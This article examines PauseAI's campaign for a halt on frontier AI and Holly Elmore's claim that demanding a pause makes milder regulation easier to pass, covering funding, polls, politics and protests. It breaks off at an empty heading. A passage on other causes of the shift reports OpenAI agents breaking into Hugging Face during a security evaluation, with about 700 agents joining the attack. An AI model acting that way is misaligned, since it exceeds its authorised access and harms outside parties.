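# PauseAI and Holly Elmore's case that pause advocacy helps even without a pause

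## PauseAI's founding, its demands and its plan for winning a pause

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement. Its members ask governments to halt the worldwide development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) until people know how to build it safely and keep it under democratic control. Two legally separate organisations use the name. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the international one, PauseAI Global, in 2023. Holly Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US, and she has argued since 2023 that demanding a pause does good even if no government agrees to one.

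### From an open letter to a movement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories did not pause.

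Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In May 2023 he put his job on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht. FLI's letter inspired the name, according to Goldman's 2026 Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI*. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later volunteers demonstrated in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul.

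Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, she describes a duty to protect sentient creatures, including animals, and writes that after the letter she saw a way to contribute that nobody was trying. She turned to protest, and was organising before her own organisation legally existed.

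Much of the argument over whether protest was wise took place among effective altruists, who try to work out, by evidence and comparison, where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Many of them count extinction caused by AI among the largest problems. Their main online venue is the Effective Altruism Forum. Its topic page, EA Forum's *PauseAI*, lists a post that Elmore, Meindertsma and Joseph Miller, who now heads PauseAI UK, wrote about an international protest. Much of the rest of the argument took place on LessWrong, a related forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk.

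Most of these readers already believed that AI could be dangerous, but they doubted that a popular movement would be useful. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising appeal for PauseAI Global, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe a fairly common view in this community that such a movement would achieve little or couldn't be built in time. When the forum's users voted on how to divide a pot of donations, Elmore had to explain, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, why they should prefer her organisation to an animal welfare fund. A donor who compares causes this way will give little weight to a treaty that looks improbable, and so has good reason to ask what the campaign achieves in the meantime.

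### Two organisations and their money

PauseAI US became a legal entity a few weeks before Meindertsma's PauseAI. PauseAI's *Legal information* dates the US group's registration as a Californian nonprofit corporation to 24 January 2024. Meindertsma's group was an informal group of volunteers until February 2024, when it became a registered foundation under Dutch law, according to PauseAI's donations page. Its board members are unpaid.

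Elmore has been PauseAI US's only executive director, and by mid-2026 it had two other employees. Meindertsma handed over leadership of PauseAI Global in December 2025 to Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had joined in November 2023 and built up the French chapter, according to the newsletter *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Meindertsma now chairs the board. Fournes replaced a leadership group of around twenty people with a small paid executive and turned the organisation into a federation. National chapters run their own campaigns under a common charter and code of conduct, and the central organisation can revoke their licence to use the brand.

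PauseAI US has never fitted neatly into that scheme. Early in 2026, PauseAI Global still listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters. By the middle of the year, da Rui and Fournes said at the top of their appeal that PauseAI US was a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. Around the start of September, PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its endorsement of the American leadership.

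Both organisations are small. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that everything PauseAI Global had done since 2023 had cost under $600,000. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*, a machine-compiled database entry, lists €715,000 in donations to the Dutch foundation by December 2025. These figures need not conflict, since the first appears to count spending rather than donations. The entry also gives PauseAI US's 2024 revenue as $288,319, citing the organisation's tax filing. For comparison, PauseAI noted in a September 2025 newsletter that AI industry lobbyists had just announced more than $100 million in spending against regulation.

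A handful of donors supply much of this income. PauseAI US raised about $100,000 in 2024 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, whose transaction record, *PauseAI US*, shows that $90,000 came from a single donation. FLI, whose letter prompted the movement, began funding PauseAI Global in 2025, which allowed it to advertise four paid posts. By April 2026 FLI was PauseAI Global's largest single funder. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's grant notice *PauseAI US* (2026) announced $200,000 for Elmore's group, about 70 percent of the group's 2024 revenue.

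Elmore complained in her appeal to forum voters that many of the usual charitable funders exclude political organisations like hers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor in AI safety, had given PauseAI US several smaller grants but gave it nothing in its main 2024 round, and Elmore had only enough money to last until the end of that year. PauseAI Global seems to have had the same problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* wrote that the fund had blocked all money for advocacy, and for anything resembling a call for violence under a definition broad enough to include jokes.

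In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes announced that PauseAI Global's money would run out in October. They asked for $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and two training conferences going. About $1 million would complete the team and start chapters in Asia, and $3.5 million would pay for lobbyists in several capitals and the organisation's first paid publicity campaigns. The shortage was already affecting the chapters. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year, all of it funded by PauseAI Global, and Joseph Miller warned that this support would stop at the end of June with no replacement yet. The French chapter was better placed, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll.

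PauseAI Global was still operating around the start of September, when its chief executive emailed supporters about the break with PauseAI US. It is unclear whether it has since raised the money to continue past October, or on what terms it might continue. Its national groups could probably survive in some form without the central office, since most began as volunteer efforts and several have their own legal entities. The coordinated international campaigns would be harder to keep up.

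### What PauseAI asks for

PauseAI addresses its demands to governments and sets no end date for the pause, whereas FLI's letter asked the laboratories to pause for six months. In its public statement, PauseAI calls for an international treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In September 2025 it removed the word "temporary" from the statement's description of the pause, explaining that some readers had taken the word as a prediction that the safety problem would soon be solved. The group's position was that nobody should race ahead while the problem remained unsolved, however long that took.

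The accompanying proposal calls for governments to set up an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train a general AI system only if its safety could be guaranteed, and could release it only once it had no dangerous capabilities. A halt by one company or country would not satisfy the demand. Da Rui and Fournes rule out asking for one, partly because opponents would answer that the West was pausing so that China could win.

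The word "until" in PauseAI's demand is ambiguous because its published plan does not specify what test would end the pause or which body would apply it. Someone who expects a reliable method of controlling advanced AI within a few years can read the demand as a delay, while someone who thinks no such method exists will read it as a ban. This vagueness probably helps the movement recruit from both groups, but it would have to be resolved before anyone could draft a treaty.

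### The published plan

PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, the group's account of how its actions are supposed to lead to a pause, starts by asking why there isn't one yet. The version from May 2026 first rules out expert and public opinion as the obstacle, arguing that experts are already worried enough and that the public already wants AI to slow down. For the claim about experts, it cites a figure of 86 percent of AI researchers who consider the control problem real and important.

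PauseAI puts most of the blame on race dynamics. The company with the best model can charge far more for it, and the country that leads expects strategic and economic power. People inside the laboratories tend to understand the risks, but their incentives favour capability over safety. Politicians often do not understand the risks, and those who did might still refuse to slow down at home because others would take the gains. PauseAI therefore insists on an international pause. It also blames a lack of urgency, since even specialists have repeatedly underestimated the speed of progress, and says people find it psychologically very hard to take in how badly things could go.

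Better information might overcome complacency, but it would not by itself end a race, because a minister who fully accepts the danger still loses if only their country stops. PauseAI proposes two solutions.

The first route to a pause is a treaty. PauseAI points to the international bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It says such agreements often begin with a few countries, typically at a summit, and that others join later. To start negotiations, politicians would need to see public awareness and support, and then feel responsible for acting. These precedents are weaker than they look, as PauseAI's own diagnosis shows, because no government expected blinding lasers or refrigerants to decide which country would dominate the century. Da Rui and Fournes concede a similar point. They write that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning,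 came about without a strong political constituency, but that the incentives to continue developing AI are so large that an AI moratorium will need voters behind it.

The second way is to stop the supply of chips. By PauseAI's account, Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use to train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause, so its volunteers should lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. In December 2025 it called a protest in Amsterdam to demand that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, with an independent Dutch regulator checking that they comply. PauseAI overstates Nvidia's hold, because Google trains its Gemini models on chips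 of its own design and could carry on if Nvidia alone stopped. A halt at TSMC or ASML would have the advantage of needing one decision instead of dozens. But whoever made that decision would bear the losses alone, which race dynamics are supposed to deter, and the chips already in data centres would go on working.

PauseAI lists four activities for reaching either outcome. It grows the movement by building online communities and local groups and by making it easy for volunteers to act. It holds protests to raise awareness and bring in recruits, and even small protests can attract good press coverage because the subject is new. Its volunteers work as amateur lobbyists who email politicians, meet them, stay in touch, and ask them to put AI risk on the agenda and draft a treaty. The group also informs the public through articles, videos, talks and debates.

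All four work mainly on what people know and feel. PauseAI describes the core problem in politics as a lack of information and emotional insight, which fits poorly with a diagnosis that puts competition first. By mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes had shifted the emphasis to public pressure, arguing that a politician can hear the case, believe it and still do nothing because no voters are pressing her to act. They list five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready to use, and the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action. They argue that their movement can help with the mandate, the international will and the response to a crisis, and they leave the other two to experts and policy organisations.

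On the theory-of-change page, though, only a pause counts as success, and by that standard the movement has achieved nothing so far. PauseAI credits none of the four activities there with any value if there is no treaty and the supply of chips continues.

Both organisations claim more elsewhere. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument, a single clear demand for people to organise around, and maintain that voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy to pass. PauseAI US goes further on its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*. It tells donors that it need not win the treaty to do good, because "most of our positive impact will likely come from moving the Overton window". The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss. If demanding a pause widens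 that range, milder safety measures may start to look reasonable by comparison. A shift in what politicians are willing to discuss is much harder to observe than a treaty, and harder still to credit to one small group of protesters.

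## Elmore's argument that demanding a pause makes lesser measures easier to pass

Elmore set out this argument in September 2023, in an essay for a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most people working on AI safety then played what she called the inside game, doing technical research or seeking quiet influence within companies and governments. She wanted them to add an outside game, in which campaigners put pressure on those institutions. She supported a global, indefinite pause for its own sake, and the first benefit she listed was that campaigning for one might bring it about. The other benefits she listed do not depend on a pause and concern moderate measures, meaning AI safety policies short of a pause, such as licensing, mandatory testing, liability and reporting rules.

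### How the demand could help without a pause

The Overton window argument is that a licensing scheme looks milder when the alternative is halting companies than when it is leaving them alone. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026), Elmore added an explanation of why such shifts last. She suggests that most people decide what is acceptable by thinking of themselves as a little more progressive or kinder than average and applying that to whatever the culture now accepts, rather than by reasoning from first principles, and then forget that they ever thought otherwise. Her main example is American acceptance of gay marriage since 2000. The argument works only if listeners see the pause and the licensing scheme as separate proposals. If they see licensing as the first step towards a halt, demanding a pause could make licensing harder to pass.

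Elmore said her broad goal was to shift the burden of proof. Critics currently have to prove that AI is dangerous, and companies may keep building until somebody does. Demanding that companies stop until AI is safe reverses this. If the public saw AI development as risky, a legislator could justify licensing without first proving that a catastrophe is coming. But in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which the LessWrong user jacobjacob hosted in 2023, Elmore told Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that she was not sure there was a safe way to learn that highly capable AI is safe. Companies cannot meet the burden while nobody knows how to prove safety, so applying the principle strictly leads to a ban and gives little guidance on licensing.

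Miles, who thought most AI had been good so far, worried instead that making every company prove in advance that its product had no problems would leave other problems unsolved for longer. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace gives a common reply, that the stakes of over-regulating are minuscule next to those of under-regulating. That follows if the danger is as large as she believes, but a sceptical legislator disputes that it is.

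Elmore also wanted to change what people compare AI policy with. Most debates treat continued development as normal, so any restriction looks like a loss, and people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If the starting point is that nobody builds AI as capable as people, developers have to argue for each step towards it, and opponents find it harder to dismiss safety advocates as Luddites. Halting more powerful systems also takes away nothing people already use, which helps her case. But people can feel the loss of a benefit they expect, too, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Elmore herself warned in 2023 that society would become entangled with advanced AI and come to like it, so her baseline gets harder to defend with each year of development.

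Politicians who want to regulate an industry need protection from its lobbyists, and Elmore expected visible public concern to provide it. She thought even a weak law could delay AI development. Her example was the American requirement to assess the environmental effects of certain construction projects before they begin. A federal body took 3.4 years on average to complete an assessment, and some experts were then talking about catastrophic AI within five years. The example makes her case look stronger than it is, because a builder has to wait for the assessment, whereas an AI company could comply with many reporting rules while it continued training. The protection also depends on how much voters care, because a legislator can safely ignore a large majority that holds its view weakly and votes on other issues.

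Elmore expected some companies to adopt stronger safety measures before any law required them, to protect their image and win favour with regulators. She took the model from campaigns against factory farming, where, as she described it, producers promise better conditions for animals when the alternative is worse for them, such as activists breaking in at night and filming. Such promises may last only as long as the pressure does. PauseAI's account of the race between AI companies also implies that a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so companies will probably start with the promises that burden them least.

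### A simple message and the charge that it is unrealistic

Elmore chose "pause" partly because it is easy to remember and hard to misread. "Regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things. "Align AI" (make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) needs a long explanation. People who half understand it might conclude that the answer is to build more advanced AI, while those who half understand a pause will probably still want developers to build less. In an early funding proposal on Manifund, Elmore wrote that she would not want to hand the topic of alignment to the voters who back environmentalism, but felt good about giving them "pause until it's safe".

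Miles found this simplicity uncomfortable. He thought a given policy had at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse, and that advocating it loudly was almost dishonest. Elmore answered that listeners take away the broader message that AI is dangerous and that there is a remedy that does not involve making it. Advocates, she said, "push in a direction rather than to precise coordinates".

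She gave much the same answer to the objection that a pause is too vague or unrealistic to ask for. In her view, advocates set out what a law should achieve, and legislators work out the wording. Congress will debate and compromise over whatever reaches it, so a campaign gains more from showing that voters want the problem solved than from drafting an ideal bill. This is plausible for a measure like licensing, which could take many workable forms, but it leaves the details to a stage at which industry lobbyists probably have the advantage.

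By the end of their conversation, Miles accepted that pausing was better than not pausing. He still doubted that advocating a pause was better than not advocating one, because political actions so often backfire. A co-organiser of an October 2023 protest was apparently unsure that a pause was good, but more confident that campaigning for one was. The co-organiser's position makes sense only if the campaign makes moderate measures more likely and those measures are worth having.

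### How the claim grew stronger

In 2023 the effect on other measures was one benefit among several, but by November 2024 it had become the main one. By then PauseAI US (2024) was telling donors that "we don't need to achieve that treaty to have positive impact", a line still on its fundraising page. Elmore used the same idea to explain why her group should lobby Congress when other AI safety organisations already did. She argued that a simpler and more demanding request from PauseAI US would make the other groups' requests seem "more reasonable and safe".

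In a comment under her forum post of 23 December 2025, Elmore complained that effective altruists saw PauseAI as a Hail Mary "instead of a strategy that works at all doses". This goes further than the 2024 appeal, because a campaign that does most of its good through a side effect may still need to reach a certain size before the effect appears. If the strategy works at all doses, a protest by 25 people does some good, and each additional person adds to it. Elmore offered no measurements to support the claim.

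By 2026 Elmore was saying that this effect had begun. In a March interview, WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), she said that statements that pushed the limits of the debate one day were common ground a month later. She said a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction could serve as a stopgap. PauseAI US tells donors on its fundraising page, "If we fall short and get strong regulation, that's still a better world."

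But in the same interview, Elmore said regulation would not be enough, because rules that target one kind of harm, or protect only children, could not keep up with systems whose general abilities were growing so fast. If she is right, many of the laws her campaign makes easier to pass would do little about the danger that motivates it.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers help to show how much depends on the value of those laws. Suppose that a pause is worth 100 units of good and a package of moderate measures is worth 10. A year of advocacy has three effects:

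- It raises the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, worth 0.001 × 100 = +0.1.
- It raises the chance of the moderate package by 3 points, worth 0.03 × 10 = +0.3.
- It provokes a backlash that takes 1 point off the package's chances, worth −0.01 × 10 = −0.1.

The total is +0.3. If advocacy has no effect on the chance of a pause, the total is still +0.2, which is the simplest form of Elmore's claim. In that case, the total turns negative once the backlash exceeds 3 points, because the campaign then hurts moderate measures more than it helps them.

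The result depends heavily on valuing the package at 10. Someone who shares Elmore's doubts about piecemeal regulation might value it at 1. The total then falls to +0.12, of which +0.1 comes from the small chance of a pause, so the campaign is mostly a bet on a pause. The example also assumes that moderate laws don't change the chance of a pause. If a licensing law satisfied voters and lowered that chance by 0.3 points, the loss would cancel the whole gain.

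### Public opinion in 2023 and 2026

If campaigners had shifted the public's Overton window since 2023, surveys should show more concern or more support for a pause. The most similar old and new questions are about extinction. In August 2023 a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov found 76 percent of US adults worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The wording differs, so the small drop means little, but there is no sign that concern has risen.

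Majorities also backed a pause before PauseAI existed. In the week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favour of a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. The think tank Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 percent. In late August 2023, 58 percent supported a six-month pause. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore says she took up the work because polls after the letter convinced her that the Overton window had already shifted. PauseAI did not cause that shift, but the letter, which itself demanded a pause, may have contributed to it.

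The 2026 poll results depend heavily on the question asked. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, writes that Americans across the political spectrum now favour a pause on AI development, and that 70 percent of Democrats support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Krueger, a computer scientist who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, wants a moratorium himself. CBS News found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. An AP-NORC poll is consistent with this. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want it slowed. Elmore claimed in late 2025 that 70 to 80 percent of the public like the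 pause position once somebody explains it, but she named no poll.

Moderate measures are more popular still. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. The public hardly needs to hear a more radical demand to find such measures reasonable. The resistance must come mainly from politicians and the industry, and voters seem to agree. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most respondents wanted new regulations and thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

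People may nevertheless care more about AI danger than they did. Elmore recalls that when she started organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her the public might support a pause but did not consider the issue important. In June 2026 she wrote that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion or guns. That ranking would be better evidence for her argument than any of the approval figures, because politicians respond to the issues people vote on, but she gives no comparable figure for 2023.

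### How the political debate changed in 2026

The change is much easier to see among politicians. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Senate candidate El-Sayed took a similar position that month, as Common Dreams reported in *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). The New York Democrat Alex Bores told Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, that the Overton window on AI was wide open. After the November midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause on advanced development should top the Democratic agenda on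 the first day of the new Congress.

According to Krueger, many people had dismissed the Sanders and Casar bill as a messaging exercise. Congress has not passed it, but under the window argument, messaging would still help. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Someone who had first heard the broader proposal might well find this one restrained. The order of events fits Elmore's theory, but legislators also narrow their bills for other reasons, such as the need for votes.

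Elmore's evidence from June is mixed. She cites the former senator Mitt Romney, who had just called extinction risk from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority". But he is a poor example of a recent convert because, as she notes, he had already written AI safety legislation in 2024. A better example is the former White House AI adviser who had wanted to "let the private sector cook", and who now endorsed a newspaper argument for stopping development if the chief executives' warnings were true. She also describes the White House using export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, and calls this a partial pause. It did not last. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced Anthropic's release of a successor.

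The companies' position has moved as well. WXXI's host played Elmore a clip of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that nobody could stop the AI bus and that people could at best steer it. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay resembles the voluntary steps that Elmore predicted, but it binds one company for a short time, which is far from a pause in PauseAI's sense. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei did not mention protesters, but he would have little incentive to credit them even if they had influenced him, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

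### Other causes of the shift

Several other developments at the same time could each explain much of this. AI became far more capable. Elmore had been hearing about AI risk for years, but she traces her alarm to ChatGPT. Incidents followed, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Krueger himself cites a growing cybersecurity crisis as the reason politicians must now act.

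Warnings from the AI industry have also helped the campaigners. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and linked the finding to warnings from industry figures. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets a Politico poll in the same way. Doubtful voters probably give more weight to a warning from someone who sells the product than to one from a protester.

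Much of the anger is about fear of job losses, data centres near people's homes and higher power bills, rather than extinction. In the midterms, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and the governor of Texas lost to a challenger who campaigned for a moratorium on building data centres. Krueger argues that these voters really wanted a pause on AI development. But the measures were about data centres, and a voter could oppose those while having no view on frontier AI.

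PauseAI was also one campaign among many. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) include trade unions, Christian leaders, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group ControlAI, with PauseAI further down the list. Even according to a call to action on the forum page of Fournes, PauseAI Global's chief executive, the events after a recent resignation opened the window about as wide as it was likely to get.

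Elmore has an answer to the point about events. She told The Inside View that allies had advised her to wait for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to make people rise up unprompted. She replied that lasting movements rarely start that way, because somebody has to have built the network that takes advantage of the shock. On this view, it would be a mistake to credit only the incident or only the campaign, since both are necessary. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the campaign's share harder to measure, because it is consistent with PauseAI having contributed a lot or almost nothing.

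National polls and a list of bills cannot show whether demanding a pause made lesser measures easier to pass, because the whole country experienced the same incidents and the same new models. Comparing places would be more informative. PauseAI US has more than 50 local groups in 25 states, so researchers could check whether legislators in those districts moved sooner than similar legislators elsewhere. They would have to allow for volunteers' tendency to start groups where people are already worried. Records of what legislators believed before and after meeting campaigners would also help. These would have to be made at the time, because Elmore's own theory is that people forget they ever changed their minds.

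## How protests and lobbying are meant to sway politicians, and what they have achieved

Elmore's argument is mainly about which policies politicians will consider. In their mid-2026 appeal for PauseAI Global, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and more or less believes it. To act on it, she would have to fight an industry that her own government is courting for investment. She tells herself that if the danger mattered, her constituents would be writing to her, and she does nothing. If voters had spent the previous six months showing her that they cared, she could have risked acting on the same briefing.

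They say this happened to them in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position but asked for more public support. In the discussion below the appeal, an Australian volunteer says a politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. These are only anecdotes, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to turn a lobbyist down.

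### What a constituency is supposed to add

A constituency, in this sense, is a group of voters who visibly care about an issue and who politicians expect will remember it at elections. To explain what makes a constituency influential, Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that a movement impresses political leaders by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view it hardly matters if volunteers' letters are clumsy, because policy experts make the argument and the letters show that voters took the trouble to write. Visible support also makes it safer for politicians to speak up. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares them to fund managers, who survive a bad year if everyone else lost money too but lose their clients if they alone were wrong.

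The authors list five conditions for a pause and leave two of them, elite agreement and the technical framework, mostly to others. Their own movement would work on the other three. It would supply a public mandate visible enough that a leader gains by signing a treaty, help create enough political will among the major powers that staying out looks unattractive, and be ready to respond to a crisis. The claim about the major powers is the weakest of the three, because PauseAI Global has no organised presence in Asia and does not run the American group.

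Da Rui and Fournes see the pause only as a tool and say they would back a better tool if one appeared. One organiser added in the discussion that the real product was a large group of voters who understood catastrophic risk. Such voters could also support red lines, an international AI agency or ways of verifying an agreement.

Elmore's mechanism works only if licensing looks mild next to a pause. In da Rui and Fournes's account, licensing benefits simply because people who would write to a legislator about a treaty would also write about licensing. They leave shifting the Overton window to more radical activists and describe their own protests as a way to show how large and serious their support is. PauseAI US wrote in its 2024 appeal that protests ultimately work by shifting the window for the public, which then affects officials. Twenty people with good press coverage might be enough to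 do that, but a constituency needs many more, spread across the districts of the politicians it wants to influence.

The two organisations differ less in practice. PauseAI US arranges meetings between voters and their representatives, while da Rui and Fournes count newspaper photographs of pause placards among their achievements.

Their claim that a constituency would help any serious safety policy assumes that people who joined to demand a pause will also work for smaller measures. PauseAI UK is at least willing to ask them to, since in the first half of 2026 it was campaigning for a law on AI companies' liability and for amendments to a cybersecurity bill. It is still unclear how many of its supporters will work for such measures.

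### The protests

A handful of people attended PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. Joseph Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he and one other campaigner held the first British protest that year, outside Google DeepMind's London office. On 13 May 2024 volunteers held coordinated protests in thirteen countries, and PauseAI called another international protest that November. By early 2025 the British group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people.

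Protesters returned to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. A commenter on PauseAI UK's account of its work said that more than 100 people had signed up and about 75 came. PauseAI had brought around 60 volunteers from several countries to London that month for PauseCon, its first training conference, so many of the protesters may already have been organisers.

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes. Pull the Plug estimated the turnout at 500. The same commenter argued that only about 150 of the marchers should count as pause supporters. Miller thought that was a little low, since many people had come for both causes, but he agreed that all the figures were rough.

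What the marchers wanted is also uncertain. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes Fournes telling them that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. He and da Rui later wrote that people who came because of present-day harms had converged on the pause "of their own accord" at an assembly after the march. A participant disputed this, recalling that tables of about eight people had only listed their worries, and that the organisers had agreed on the pause demand before the march. The coalition's official statement, summarised in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), included a global pause on frontier research. A politician looking for Tilly's unity would have found a joint demand, but could not have known how many marchers saw it as their main concern.

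The movement grew much faster after September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the company's head of alignment science replied that he was right. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days, and campaigners demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles a volunteer who had put her astrophysics degree on hold and helped organise an emergency protest after the resignation. This is the best evidence that PauseAI can make use of a crisis, because it had a recognisable name and people ready to organise when others raised the alarm.

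The Venezuelan newspaper CiudadCCS reported in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* that nearly 1,000 people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. Attendance had more than tripled since February. This was faster growth than PauseAI UK's earlier estimate that its protests doubled in size about every seven months, but the September news makes it hard to treat as a steady trend. If at least 20,000 people signed up in September, no more than one in twenty of them marched in November. Signing up online shows little commitment, though many of those who did so no doubt live far from London.

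Other groups now make similar demands. In October, a nationwide American protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026). The organisers' page lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union and the Women's March, but neither PauseAI organisation (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). In November, PauseAI's French chapter and another group, Stop The AI Race, called a Paris march for a US–China agreement (L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*). On 5 December, hundreds joined a London march led by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026). PauseAI may have helped to make the demand familiar, but these protests suggest that others would have taken it up anyway.

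### Meetings with politicians

Felix De Simone, PauseAI US's organising director, began lobbying in Washington in August 2024. By that November he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, about 3 percent of the total, and he planned to reach more than 50 others within six months. He told potential donors that many of these offices had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and that a few were open to a pause. He was describing his own work to people he wanted to fund it, but if his account is accurate, an early visitor could shape how an office understood the subject.

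In April 2026 PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington, with a day of training, two days for meetings in Congress and a protest outside the Capitol. De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 participants. This can't be compared with his earlier count of offices, because several participants might attend the same meeting. The volunteers asked for a global treaty, public statements on extinction risk and, more moderately, support for a bipartisan Senate bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI. Da Rui and Fournes expect a constituency to work this way, with the same voters asking for both a pause and something less. Most volunteers met staffers, who are polite to nearly everyone, so it was hard to tell what the meetings achieved.

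The British group's results are easier to trace. In October 2025 it screened a documentary in Parliament about a failed Californian AI safety bill. Two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staffers came. In December it proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent every MP a memo and drafted parts of some speeches. Miller believes three MPs used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled one of the group's amendments to the cybersecurity bill.

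In Germany, volunteers have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures on a call for red lines. A second PauseCon, in Brussels in February 2026, trained around 80 people from fifteen countries. It ended with a public conference in the European Parliament, which eight of the 720 MEPs attended.

Most of this work is briefing and drafting, which da Rui and Fournes describe as outside PauseAI's core role. A few capable volunteers with parliamentary contacts could have done much of it without a mass movement. The emails that chapters organise fit the theory better. Twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries before an AI summit in India, but da Rui and Fournes do not name a politician who changed position because of the emails.

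### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

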